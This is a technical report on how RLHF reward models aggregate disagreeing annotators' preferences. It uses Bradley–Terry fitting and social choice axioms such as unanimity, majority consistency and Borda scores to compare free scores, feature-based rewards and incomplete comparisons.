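# Free scores versus feature-based reward models: where violations of unanimity and majority rule come from

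## What is a reward model, and when does it respect its annotators' preferences?

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. To build one, developers of language models ask people, called annotators, to read a prompt with two possible responses and pick the better one. They then fit the reward model by looking for scores that put the chosen responses above the rejected ones. These scores stand in for human judgment during the language model's training. Annotators often disagree, so a single set of scores also determines whose preference prevails. Reward models can fail two requirements for respecting annotators' preferences. The weaker one is that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. The stronger one is that the same should hold for majority preferences, at least when they fit together into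 a ranking.

A reward model is one part of a larger procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally use an optimizer to make the language model more likely to generate high-scoring responses. RLHF is now one stage in a longer training sequence that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Developers use it mostly to train style and preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

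### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item i has a score r_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps.

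Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimizing a sum with one term, the logistic loss, for each comparison:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap in a correctly ordered pair always lowers it further, though by less and less. For a wrongly ordered pair, the loss grows almost in proportion to the gap.

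A second optimization then trains the language model to maximize the average fitted score of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score and β sets how strongly the optimization favors high scores. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.5 higher, that one becomes 1.65 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 148 times as likely with β = 10. A small error that puts two scores in the wrong order can therefore greatly change what the language model writes.

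### Why fitting one score is a form of voting

The usual justification of the Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the assumptions this requires: every response has one true utility, each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. On this view, a dissenting annotator has misjudged the response, and the error will average out with enough data.

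The evidence on actual annotators fits this poorly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, even though the count left out pairs on which people had only slight preferences. The researchers sorted a sample of these cases by hand and traced most to differences in taste or interpretation, such as how long an answer should be or what a vague prompt was asking for. Errors played a part in a minority. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences within every country over which values a response should reflect. The survey team had written the responses to bring out such differences, so the result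 shows that the divisions exist but is weak evidence of how often an ordinary pair of responses would expose them.

If the annotators really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to counting their votes. Suppose ten annotators compare responses a and b, and seven prefer a. With d for the gap r_a − r_b, the total loss is 7·log(1 + e^(−d)) + 3·log(1 + e^d). It is smallest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = log(7/3), or about 0.85, so the gap is the vote margin on another scale. With a third response c, the gap between a and c has to equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. The gaps implied by the three vote counts may not add up this way, and then the fit has to compromise. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, can help determine which compromise results if we treat annotators as voters and responses as candidates.

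### Free scores and feature-based rewards

In the simplest reward model, every response has its own score, which the fit can raise or lower without changing any other. Such scores are called free scores, or a tabular reward. Public rankings of chatbots and Bradley–Terry rankings of sports teams both use them. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Their regression has one column for each of 116 chatbots. In each vote's row, the columns for the two chatbots being compared hold +1 and −1, and the rest hold 0. The fitted coefficient of a column is that chatbot's score.

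A feature-based reward computes the score from a description of the response instead. The description is a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(y), and in the linear case the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ_1·φ_1(y) + … + θ_d·φ_d(y).

The weights θ are the same for all responses. Free scores are the special case in which each response has its own indicator feature. With three responses, the feature vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the weighted sum for the k-th response is θ_k. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (1, −1, 0), which is the kind of row in the Compar:IA regression.

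When responses share a feature, their scores depend on the same coefficient. Zilinskas and colleagues also added formatting columns to the same regression, including one for the difference in bold text between the two answers. The coefficient for bold applies to every vote, whichever chatbots are involved, so changing it shifts the scores of all heavily formatted answers at once. In the extreme case, two responses have identical features and must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, two of which are identical on a coarse set of features. Those two get equal scores even though people prefer one to the other two-thirds of the time.

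Reward models for language models are feature-based. In the default design that Lambert describes, a language model reads the prompt and the response, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the last token (the features) into a single number. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026), built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, use this design. Training adjusted both the linear layer and the language model, so the features changed too. Theorists often hold the features fixed. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats the language model as a fixed encoder, so the reward is a linear function of known features. Its results apply exactly to a reward model with a frozen encoder, but only by analogy to one trained end to end.

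Free scores don't suit responses as they do chatbots, partly because there are far too few comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset has about N/2 comparisons for N responses, since each response appears in only one pair, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N·log N. Chatbot rankings easily have enough; one of them had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots. In a typical reward-model dataset, nothing would connect the free scores in one pair to those in another. The language model also keeps producing new responses during reinforcement learning. These would have no free scores, however much data had been collected, because no annotator has seen them, but a feature-based reward can score anything that has features.

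### What it means to respect preferences

In a small example, five annotators rank three responses to the same prompt. Three of them rank the responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the other two rank them b, c, a. The full list of rankings is the profile. If all five annotators judge all three pairs, the result is fifteen votes, five per pair, and the data are called complete comparisons. If nobody judged a against c, the comparisons would be incomplete.

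| Response | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| b | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| c | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

**Unanimity**, or Pareto optimality, requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Here all five prefer b to c, so b must score higher than c. The requirement doesn't constrain the other two pairs. Large groups seldom agree completely, but Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom as a minimum requirement because every standard voting rule meets it and a method that fails it disregards the clearest signal voters can send. Agreement is more common when there are few voters, as in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), where the voters are written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation there means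 that a response can be both less helpful and more harmful than another and still earn more reward.

**Pairwise majority consistency** requires the rewards to reproduce the ranking formed by all the majority preferences together, if they form one. In the example, a beats both b and c by three to two, and b beats c unanimously, so the rewards must rank a first, b second and c third. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three annotators hold the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the axiom imposes no requirement in this case, as Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) observe in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.

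The **Borda score** of a response is its total number of wins, or equivalently its average share of wins, over all its comparisons. The last column of the table gives scores of 7 for b, 6 for a and 2 for c, or 70%, 60% and 20% of the votes in which each took part. b comes first, although a majority prefers a to b. The two annotators who dislike a put it last, and a loses more wins from this than it gains from the narrow majority.

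A ranking is **realizable** if some function in the permitted class produces it on the given responses. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with a single feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c. A linear reward multiplies the feature by one weight, so a positive weight gives the order c, b, a and a negative weight gives a, b, c. The other four possible rankings are not realizable. Two features can make all six realizable. Hollender and Kraiczy note that if three responses do not lie on one line, a linear reward can produce any score gaps among them, just as free scores can. But if the number of features stays fixed as responses are added, some rankings eventually become unrealizable, because the number of realizable rankings grows only polynomially with the number of responses, while the number of all rankings grows factorially.

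Ge and colleagues require pairwise majority consistency only when the majority ranking is realizable, since otherwise no choice of weights could satisfy it. This report does the same. Ge and colleagues also assume that each voter's own ranking is realizable. A linear reward that reproduces any one voter's ranking respects every unanimous preference. So if a fitted reward violates unanimity in their setting, it does so even though a suitable linear reward exists.

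### Three places where a failure can start

Halpern and colleagues observe that the voting rule inside a Bradley–Terry fit is hard to see in practice because the comparisons are sparse and the reward has to come from a parametric function. Without these two features, only the voting rule remains. Any violation could therefore come from the sparse comparisons, the parametric function, or the rule itself, and the five annotators can illustrate each case.

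One source of violations is the aggregation rule. When scores are free and every pair is compared, the fitted scores follow total wins, so b ends up above a even though a majority prefers a. The way the fit adds up votes is the only possible cause here, because no comparisons are missing and the model can represent every ranking.

The choice of which pairs to compare also affects the scores. Suppose nobody compares a with c. The votes between a and b still favor a by three to two, and free scores now place a above b, although none of the five annotators' preferences have changed. Here the change restores the majority's order, but another choice of pairs could produce scores that contradict the majority.

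The last is the function class. If the only feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, a linear reward cannot produce the order b, a, c, even with complete data. Shared weights can also do harm when the model can represent a suitable ranking, because a weight that improves the fit on some pairs may worsen it on others. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward fitted to complete comparisons can reverse a preference that every voter shares.

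## Why do free scores and complete comparisons respect unanimity?

Ge and colleagues found that linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference. This cannot happen with free scores and complete comparisons, because the fitted scores rank responses by total wins, and a response that everyone prefers to another always has more wins. The proof uses one derivative and a counting argument.

### The fit reproduces every response's total wins

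Suppose n voters each judge every pair of responses, and let w_ij be the number who prefer i to j. Every pair gets n votes, so w_ij + w_ji = n. Let W_i, the total wins of response i, be the sum of w_ij over all other responses j.

Free scores allow r_i to move while all the others stay put. As r_i rises, each vote for i over j lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(r_i − r_j), which is the chance the model gave to the opposite vote. Each vote for j over i raises the loss at a rate of σ(r_i − r_j). Adding up all the votes that involve i gives the derivative of the total loss L:

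∂L/∂r_i = Σ_(j≠i) [ n·σ(r_i − r_j) − w_ij ].

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, and therefore

Σ_(j≠i) n·σ(r_i − r_j) = W_i.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i, and the right side is i's actual number of wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state the same property for sports teams and credit it to a 1979 paper by Fienberg. The property holds for any schedule, as long as the predicted wins are summed over the games that took place.

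The model doesn't have to get any single pair right. In the five-voter profile, where three voters rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c. (Only gaps matter, so c can sit at zero.) These scores predict the following votes:

| Pair | Actual votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 to 2 | 2.12 to 2.88 |
| a against c | 3 to 2 | 3.88 to 1.12 |
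| b against c | 5 to 0 | 4.12 to 0.88 |

The prediction for every pair is off by 0.88 votes, and in the first row it favors b although the majority prefers a. But a gets 0.88 too few wins against b and 0.88 too many against c, so its predicted total is exactly 6. The errors for b and c also cancel, giving totals of 7 and 2.

### More wins mean a higher score

The next step is to show that matching the totals fixes the order of the scores. One small obstacle is that the predicted wins of a and b are sums over different opponents, since a does not meet itself and b does not meet itself. To remove it, imagine that every response also meets a copy of itself and splits those n votes evenly. The model predicts an even split too, because σ(0) = 1/2. Both sides of the equation grow by n/2, which gives

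W_i + n/2 = F(r_i), where F(t) = n·Σ_j σ(t − r_j).

The sum in F now runs over all the responses, so F is the same function for all of them. Each term rises with t, so F is strictly increasing. A response with more wins therefore has a higher score, and two responses with the same number of wins have equal scores. Halpern and colleagues use this argument in their short proof.

For the five voters, F(t) = 5·[σ(t) + σ(t − 1.24) + σ(t − 1.55)]. F is 9.5 at b's score, 8.5 at a's and 4.5 at c's. Each value includes 2.5 wins from the imaginary matches, and subtracting them leaves 7 wins for b, 6 for a and 2 for c.

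A standard Borda election would give the same totals. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, so a candidate's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals it beats there. Response b gets one point from each of three voters and two from each of the other two, for a total of 7. Some authors instead count wins minus defeats, which gives +4 for b, +2 for a and −6 for c. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* uses this version and notes that it is the usual point total on a different scale.

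### Why unanimous support brings more wins

Now suppose that every voter prefers response x to response y, and take any third response z. A voter who ranks y above z must also rank x above z, because x stands above y in that voter's ranking. So x wins at least as many votes against z as y does. In the direct comparison, x takes all n votes and y takes none. Summing over all opponents gives

W_x ≥ W_y + n.

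Since scores follow total wins, x gets the higher score, and unanimity holds.

In the five-voter profile, b and c beat a equally often, so b leads c by 7 wins to 2, the smallest lead a unanimously preferred response can have with five voters.

The order is guaranteed, but the gap in scores can be small. The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so with m responses the slope of F is at most n·m/4. A lead of n wins therefore guarantees a score gap of at least 4/m. For three responses this minimum is 1.33, and the actual gap between b and c is 1.55. For 100 responses the minimum is only 0.04, and with a gap that small, the predicted chance of a preference that all voters share is 51%.

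Some profiles come very close to this limit. Suppose half the voters rank x first and y second, followed by 98 other responses, and the other half rank those 98 in the opposite order, followed by x and then y. Voters split evenly on every pair except x and y, and the fitted gap between x and y is about 0.04. The scores therefore preserve the unanimous preference for x over y, but optimizing a language model against them with β = 1 would make x only 4% more likely relative to y than before.

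### When the loss has no minimum

The derivative argument assumes that some finite set of scores minimizes the loss. Ford worked out in 1957 when such scores exist. Butler and Whelan state the condition for teams that play games. It must be impossible to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between them. With complete comparisons, this means that a chain of wins must lead from any response to any other.

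The five-voter profile meets the condition even though all five voters prefer b to c. Two voters prefer c to a, and three prefer a to b, so a chain runs from c to b through a. Scores can therefore be finite even when voters are unanimous on one pair.

If the two voters who ranked a last switch to the ranking b, a, c, the condition fails. Response c now loses all ten of its votes, so lowering its score always reduces the loss, and no finite score is best. The gap between the scores of a and b still converges to log(3/2), or about 0.41, because three of the five voters prefer a. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) describes the opposite case, where the score of a player who wins at least once and never loses diverges to infinity.

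This can happen even when no response wins or loses every comparison. In an example from Butler and Whelan, two teams play each other twice and win one game each, and two other teams do the same. A team from the first pair then wins the only game between the pairs. Every team has at least one win and one loss, but because of that one game, the fit makes the first pair infinitely stronger and gives either of its teams a 100% chance of beating either team in the second pair.

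With complete comparisons, total wins still determine the order in these cases. The responses fall into ranked groups, and each response wins every vote against the responses in lower groups. Members of the same group have the same number of wins against responses outside it, so the earlier argument applies to the comparisons within the group. A member of a higher group has more total wins than any member of a lower one, because it wins every vote against everyone in that lower group and everything below it.

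Researchers have stated the result without finite scores in two ways. Ge and colleagues accept any ranking that comes from parameters whose loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Butler and Whelan replace the score with a team's average fitted chance of winning against all the others. This average stays finite when the score does not, and it equals the team's actual share of wins after a balanced schedule.

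In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, so no score reaches infinity. If all scores start equal and the steps are small enough, the scores stay in the right order throughout training. Whenever two responses have the same score, the model predicts equally many wins for both, so the one with more actual wins moves up relative to the other. It can't fall behind later, because the two scores would first have to become equal again.

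### Why an equal penalty keeps the order

Developers can also make sure that a minimum exists by penalizing large scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add (λ/2)·Σ r_i² to the loss, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Large scores now cost more than they can save, so the total has a single, finite minimum. The condition at that minimum becomes

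W_i + n/2 = F(r_i) + λ·r_i.

The right side is still one strictly increasing function that applies to every response, so the scores still rank responses by total wins, although the predicted wins no longer match the actual wins exactly. With λ = 1, the gap between b and a in the five-voter profile shrinks from 0.31 to 0.22, and the gap between a and c from 1.24 to 0.90.

The penalty must have the same strength for every score. If λ differed between responses, each would have its own function on the right side, and a heavily penalized response could rank below one with fewer wins. With feature-based rewards, developers usually penalize the weights, which can affect two responses with different features quite differently, so this proof doesn't guarantee their order.

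### From tournaments to reward models

The equality of predicted and actual wins was known long before reward learning. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. Daniels restated it in 1969 and Jech in 1983. These earlier writers all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the preference probabilities, and they used total wins to recover the players' true strengths.

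Zermelo also gave an algorithm for computing the scores, which *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) takes as its starting point for a faster one. Butler and Whelan describe a simple procedure from Ford's paper that makes the role of total wins easy to see. It works with strengths π_i = e^(r_i) and repeatedly replaces each one by

W_i / Σ_(j≠i) [ n / (π_i + π_j) ].

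If all strengths start at 1, the sum is the same for every response, so the first round produces strengths proportional to total wins. For the five voters, these strengths are 1.4 for b, 1.2 for a and 0.4 for c. Later rounds adjust the gaps between them until predicted wins match actual wins.

In 1983, Stephen Goddard objected to ranking by victories in round-robin tournaments and proposed another method. *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, a reply in the same journal, argued that his own objections defeated his criterion of fairness, and described a general class of competition models that lead to ranking by victories.

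*Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) connected the tournament result to voting. Halpern and colleagues credit that paper with the version closest to the modern theorem, which allows any pattern of vote shares. This matters when annotators truly disagree, because they have no common set of strengths for the fit to recover. For example, no Bradley–Terry model could produce the five voters' votes, but the fitted scores still follow total wins.

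Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for reward learning. They treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which is information that affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model. The theorem also covers other kinds of hidden context, such as the annotator's mood or the instruction they were following, because it depends only on the share of votes each response receives.

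A simulation also tested the result, using numbers between 0 and 1 as the alternatives. An alternative below 0.8 was worth its own value, while one above 0.8 was worth either twice its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The highest numbers were worth the most on average over the coin flip, but their Borda shares were only about 0.45 to 0.55, the same as for alternatives between about 0.35 and 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda shares and differed from the average values, as the theorem predicts.

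Ge and colleagues cite a proof by Noothigattu and others that a Bradley–Terry fit satisfies unanimity when the reward function is unrestricted.

### What the proof assumes

The proof never uses the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose. It does rely on several facts about the data and the fit:

- Every score is free, so the derivative for each response can reach zero separately. When responses share a weight, they also share an equation, and too many predicted wins for one response can make up for too few for another. The number of parameters is not decisive in itself. A linear reward is as flexible as free scores when there are only three responses and they do not lie on one line, so any finite fit to complete comparisons respects unanimity there too, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out.

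- Every response meets the same opponents equally often. Without this, F would differ from one response to another, and more wins might only reflect more comparisons or easier opponents. Halpern and colleagues' version is slightly more general: some opponents may appear more often than others, provided that they do so in the same proportion for every response.

- The same voters judge all the pairs, and each voter's answers form a ranking. The total-wins theorem doesn't need this, but the proof of unanimity does. Suppose all n voters choose x over y, y over both z and v, and both z and v over x. Then y has 2n wins and x only n, so y scores higher although everyone chose x over it. No voter with a consistent ranking could give these answers, but the same totals could arise if different groups of people judged different pairs.

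- The fit minimizes the logistic loss, whose slopes turn the condition at the minimum into a simple count of wins. Other losses can give more weight to wins over some opponents than over others, so the scores need not follow total wins. Unanimity is sturdier. With free scores and complete comparisons, it holds at any finite minimum of a smooth convex loss that keeps falling as the chosen response's lead grows, because x has at least as many votes as y against every third response and all the votes between the two.

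- The curve that turns score gaps into probabilities is strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with a curve that may have flat stretches. Two responses can then have different scores but the same predicted wins, so the paper recommends ranking them by predicted wins instead.

- The loss has a finite minimum, or an equal penalty supplies one. Otherwise the result applies to the order that the scores approach as the loss falls toward its lower limit.

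## Which failures remain even with free scores and complete comparisons?

With free scores and complete comparisons, the fitted ranking respects every unanimous preference but can violate majority preferences. In the five-voter profile, the majority ranking is a, b, c, but the fitted scores put b first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use this profile, with three colors as the options, to argue that RLHF fails majority rule.

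Earlier examples of violations of majority rule had other possible causes. Ge and colleagues explain that their own example involved linear rewards, while the one Noothigattu and others found depended on comparing some pairs more often than others. The five-voter profile involves neither, so only the aggregation rule can be responsible.

### How total wins overrule a majority

Free scores fitted to complete comparisons can still violate majority rule because they rank responses by total wins, which depend on the margin of each victory. Suppose five voters compare three responses, and a beats both b and c by 3–2, while b beats c by 5–0. A majority prefers a to b, but the fit ranks b higher because b has seven wins in total and a has six.

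Much larger majorities can lose in this way. Suppose a fraction p of the voters rank x first and y second among m responses, and everyone else ranks y first and x last. Per voter, x averages p(m − 1) wins, and y averages p(m − 2) + (1 − p)(m − 1). Response y outscores x whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. This threshold is two-thirds for three responses and 90% for ten, so with ten responses x can lose to y even if 89% of voters put x first. But a response that beats every other one by a majority can never get the lowest score, because it wins more than half of all its votes and the average response wins exactly half.

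The result also depends on which other responses are in the set. Without c, the fit would place a above b by log(3/2), or 0.41. With c, b leads by 0.31, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to this because it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two options to depend only on how voters rank those two. Near-copies of c strengthen the effect. If the set contains k versions of c, and voters rank them next to one another, b's lead over a is 2k − 1 wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many variants of the same answer, so k may depend more on how developers sampled the responses than on what people want.

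### Is majority consistency the right standard?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a language model should return the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other one in a majority vote, whenever one exists. They regard it as the choice that best represents the group. It is also stable, since a new response can't displace it unless a majority prefers the new one. When majority preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner, they would have the model choose at random among the leading responses, with probabilities that depend on the vote margins.

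The opposing view is that b is a better compromise because nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five voters rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as a measure of broad acceptability, which favors responses that no group strongly objects to over polarizing ones. This is a defensible aim for a system that serves everyone with the same reward model. The usual criticism is that the Borda score rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the loss function may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, but other parts of training could have the same effect.

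Neither standard measures how strongly people feel. Suppose the three voters who rank a first assign values of 1, 0.9 and 0 to a, b and c, and the other two assign 0, 1 and 0.5. The total value is 4.7 for b and 3 for a. If the three instead assign 1, 0.1 and 0, and the two assign 0.8, 1 and 0.9, the total is 4.6 for a and 2.3 for b. All five rankings are the same in both cases, so b's extra wins do not prove that it would satisfy people more. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that comparisons cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average value unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage.

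Majority consistency also makes the outcome jump when support crosses 50%. If 100 voters hold the same two rankings as the original five, with 51 ranking the responses a, b, c and 49 ranking them b, c, a, the majority ranking is a, b, c. If two voters switch from the larger group to the smaller one, the majority ranking becomes b, c, a, and a falls from first place to last. Total wins barely change, with a dropping from 102 to 98, b rising from 149 to 151, and c rising from 49 to 51. The fitted order is b, a, c both before and after the switch, and it changes only when the first group grows past two-thirds of the voters or shrinks below one-third.

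No smoother set of scores can avoid this. To change gradually from one majority ranking to the other, the scores of a, b and c would all have to be equal at 50%, which would erase b's lead over c even though all 100 voters prefer b to c.

Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is desirable for linear rewards, since in many applications it may be better to interpolate between two groups than to let the larger one decide alone. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which aims to represent groups in proportion to their size, studies a family of rules with an adjustable parameter. The rules violate pairwise majority consistency at every finite value of the parameter, and only the limiting rule satisfies it. Violating majority rule is therefore a defect only if majority rule was the goal, whereas it is hard to think of a goal that would justify reversing a unanimous preference.

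### When each pair has only one label

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails these criteria. They answer that developers usually have only one person judge each pair. They prove that reward learning then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a Condorcet winner get the highest score.

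The theorem assumes that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and even a single annotator's answers may form a cycle. The reward function is unrestricted, as Nasipuri and colleagues note. The theorem therefore covers free scores fitted to complete comparisons with one label per pair, but not datasets in which some pairs have no label.

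The argument applies the total-wins theorem to a single vote per pair. If the labels on m responses form a ranking, the top response wins m − 1 comparisons, the next one m − 2, and so on down to zero. No two totals are equal, so the scores reproduce the ranking. If the labels don't form a ranking but one response wins all its comparisons, that response still scores highest, because it has m − 1 wins and every other response has lost to it and so has at most m − 2.

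Xiao and colleagues derive the order of the scores from the point where the slope of the loss is zero. This step needs a repair, because when one response wins every comparison, no finite scores minimize the loss and no such point exists. The conclusion still holds for the order that the scores approach, or if the loss penalizes all scores equally.

The more serious difficulty is what "majority" means here. Xiao and colleagues define it as more than half of the labels collected for a pair. When there is only one label, the annotator who gave it is the majority, whatever everyone else thinks. To see how much this matters, suppose the five voters divide the work, and a randomly drawn voter judges each pair. There are four possible sets of labels:

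| Labels | Chance | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| a over b, a over c, b over c | 36% | a, b, c |
| b over a, a over c, b over c | 24% | b, a, c |
| b over a, c over a, b over c | 16% | b, c, a |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 24% | three-way tie |

Whenever the labels form a ranking, the scores reproduce it, as the theorem guarantees. But the scores match the five voters' majority ranking only 36% of the time, and another 40% of the time they put b first. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and b ties with c, although all five voters prefer b to c.

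Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting can violate unanimity. When the labels form a cycle, all the scores are equal, even though each pair's only label favors one side. They regard this as unavoidable if an annotator's own preferences can be cyclic. In the example, however, every voter has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only because different voters judged different pairs.

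Collecting more labels would represent the five voters better, but it would bring back the violation of majority rule. As the number of randomly drawn voters per pair grows, the vote shares approach 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c and 100% for b over c, and the fitted scores again rank b first.

The labeling practice that Xiao and colleagues cite to support their assumption is a special case. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions described giving annotators four to nine responses to rank, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot form a cycle, and majority consistency only requires the scores to reproduce that person's ranking. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a fit preserves consistent labels, but weak evidence that RLHF succeeds by respecting the majority of a wider population.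 Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority criteria "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labeling.

### Replacing several labels with the majority's choice

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote each become a single label. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects already do this and treat the minority's labels as noise.

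With free scores, this step changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule. Each pair now has one vote, so the scores rank responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win. In the five-voter profile, a wins two majorities, b wins one and c wins none, so the scores follow the majority ranking. The same happens whenever the majority preferences form a ranking, because the totals again run from m − 1 down to zero.

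Unanimity also holds, by the same reasoning as for total wins. If every voter prefers x to y, then x beats y and also wins a majority against every other response that y beats. This assumes that no vote ends in a tie, because a tied pair would contribute no label and the responses would no longer all have the same number of comparisons. An odd number of voters or a tie-breaking rule prevents ties. The result also depends on free scores, since majority labels do not guarantee unanimity under linear rewards.

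Fitting to majority labels discards the margins. If 100 people compare two responses and split 51 to 49, an ordinary fit separates the scores by only 0.04. With majority labels, the response with 51 votes wins its only comparison, and the gap between the scores grows without limit unless a penalty or early stopping prevents it. Reinforcement learning could then nearly eliminate a response that 49% of people prefer.

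This conflicts with another aim in the same paper. Xiao and colleagues argue that if three of five voters prefer one of two responses, the language model should generate it 60% of the time, so that it doesn't ignore the other two voters. The ordinary fit makes this possible, because its gap of log(3/2) leads to exactly 60% if the two responses start out equally likely and β = 1. Majority labels would be the same whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0, so no later step could recover the 60% from them.

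### Which violations point to the features?

A trained reward model may score b above a even though a majority prefers a. This violation alone is not evidence against the model's features, because free scores might also rank b above a. Fitting free scores to the same votes tests this directly. If b still scores above a, the aggregation rule is enough to explain the violation.

Dong and colleagues make a related distinction by splitting a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The excess is measured against an ideal predictor that has the vote share for every pair. The embedding loss arises when features fail to distinguish responses that people judge differently. The agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the scores and the vote shares that can be predicted from the features. Features that distinguish every response reduce the embedding loss to zero, but the agreement cost can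 remain, as it does when free scores mispredict every pair in the five-voter profile. The split does not fully isolate the aggregation rule when the reward is a linear function of the features, because the agreement cost then also includes any error from the linear restriction.

A unanimity violation is more informative, because free scores cannot reverse a preference that all voters share if the same voters judged every pair and each had a consistent ranking. In that case, the violation must come from the restriction on the reward function, provided that the fit has converged. Otherwise, the wrong order could be left over from the initial scores.

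Nasipuri and colleagues fitted one linear reward to 500 elections, each with five people ranking four statements. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Free scores would have reversed none of the unanimous ones, so if the fit converged, the linear restriction accounts for all of the 2.24%. It may account for only part of the 22.71%, and we cannot tell how large that part is because the experiment did not include a fit with free scores.

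## What breaks when some pairs are never compared?

If voters never compare some pairs, free scores can reverse a preference that every voter shares. The loss and the flexibility of the scores haven't changed, so the missing comparisons must be the cause. The proof for complete comparisons relied on every response being compared with the same set of others, which is no longer true when pairs are missing.

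### Wins against different opponents

Let n_ij be the number of votes between responses i and j, which can now be zero. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted wins still equal its actual wins:

Σ_(j≠i) n_ij·σ(r_i − r_j) = W_i.

With complete comparisons, a single increasing function connected scores to wins for all responses. Now each response has its own function,

F_i(t) = Σ_(j≠i) n_ij·σ(t − r_j),

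because each has its own mix of opponents. A response with many wins against weak opponents may need a lower score than one with a few wins against strong ones.

This is why free scores put a above b in the five-voter profile when nobody compares a with c, even though b wins 7 of its 10 votes and a wins only 3 of its 5. All of a's votes were against b, whereas five of b's seven wins were against c, which never won a vote.

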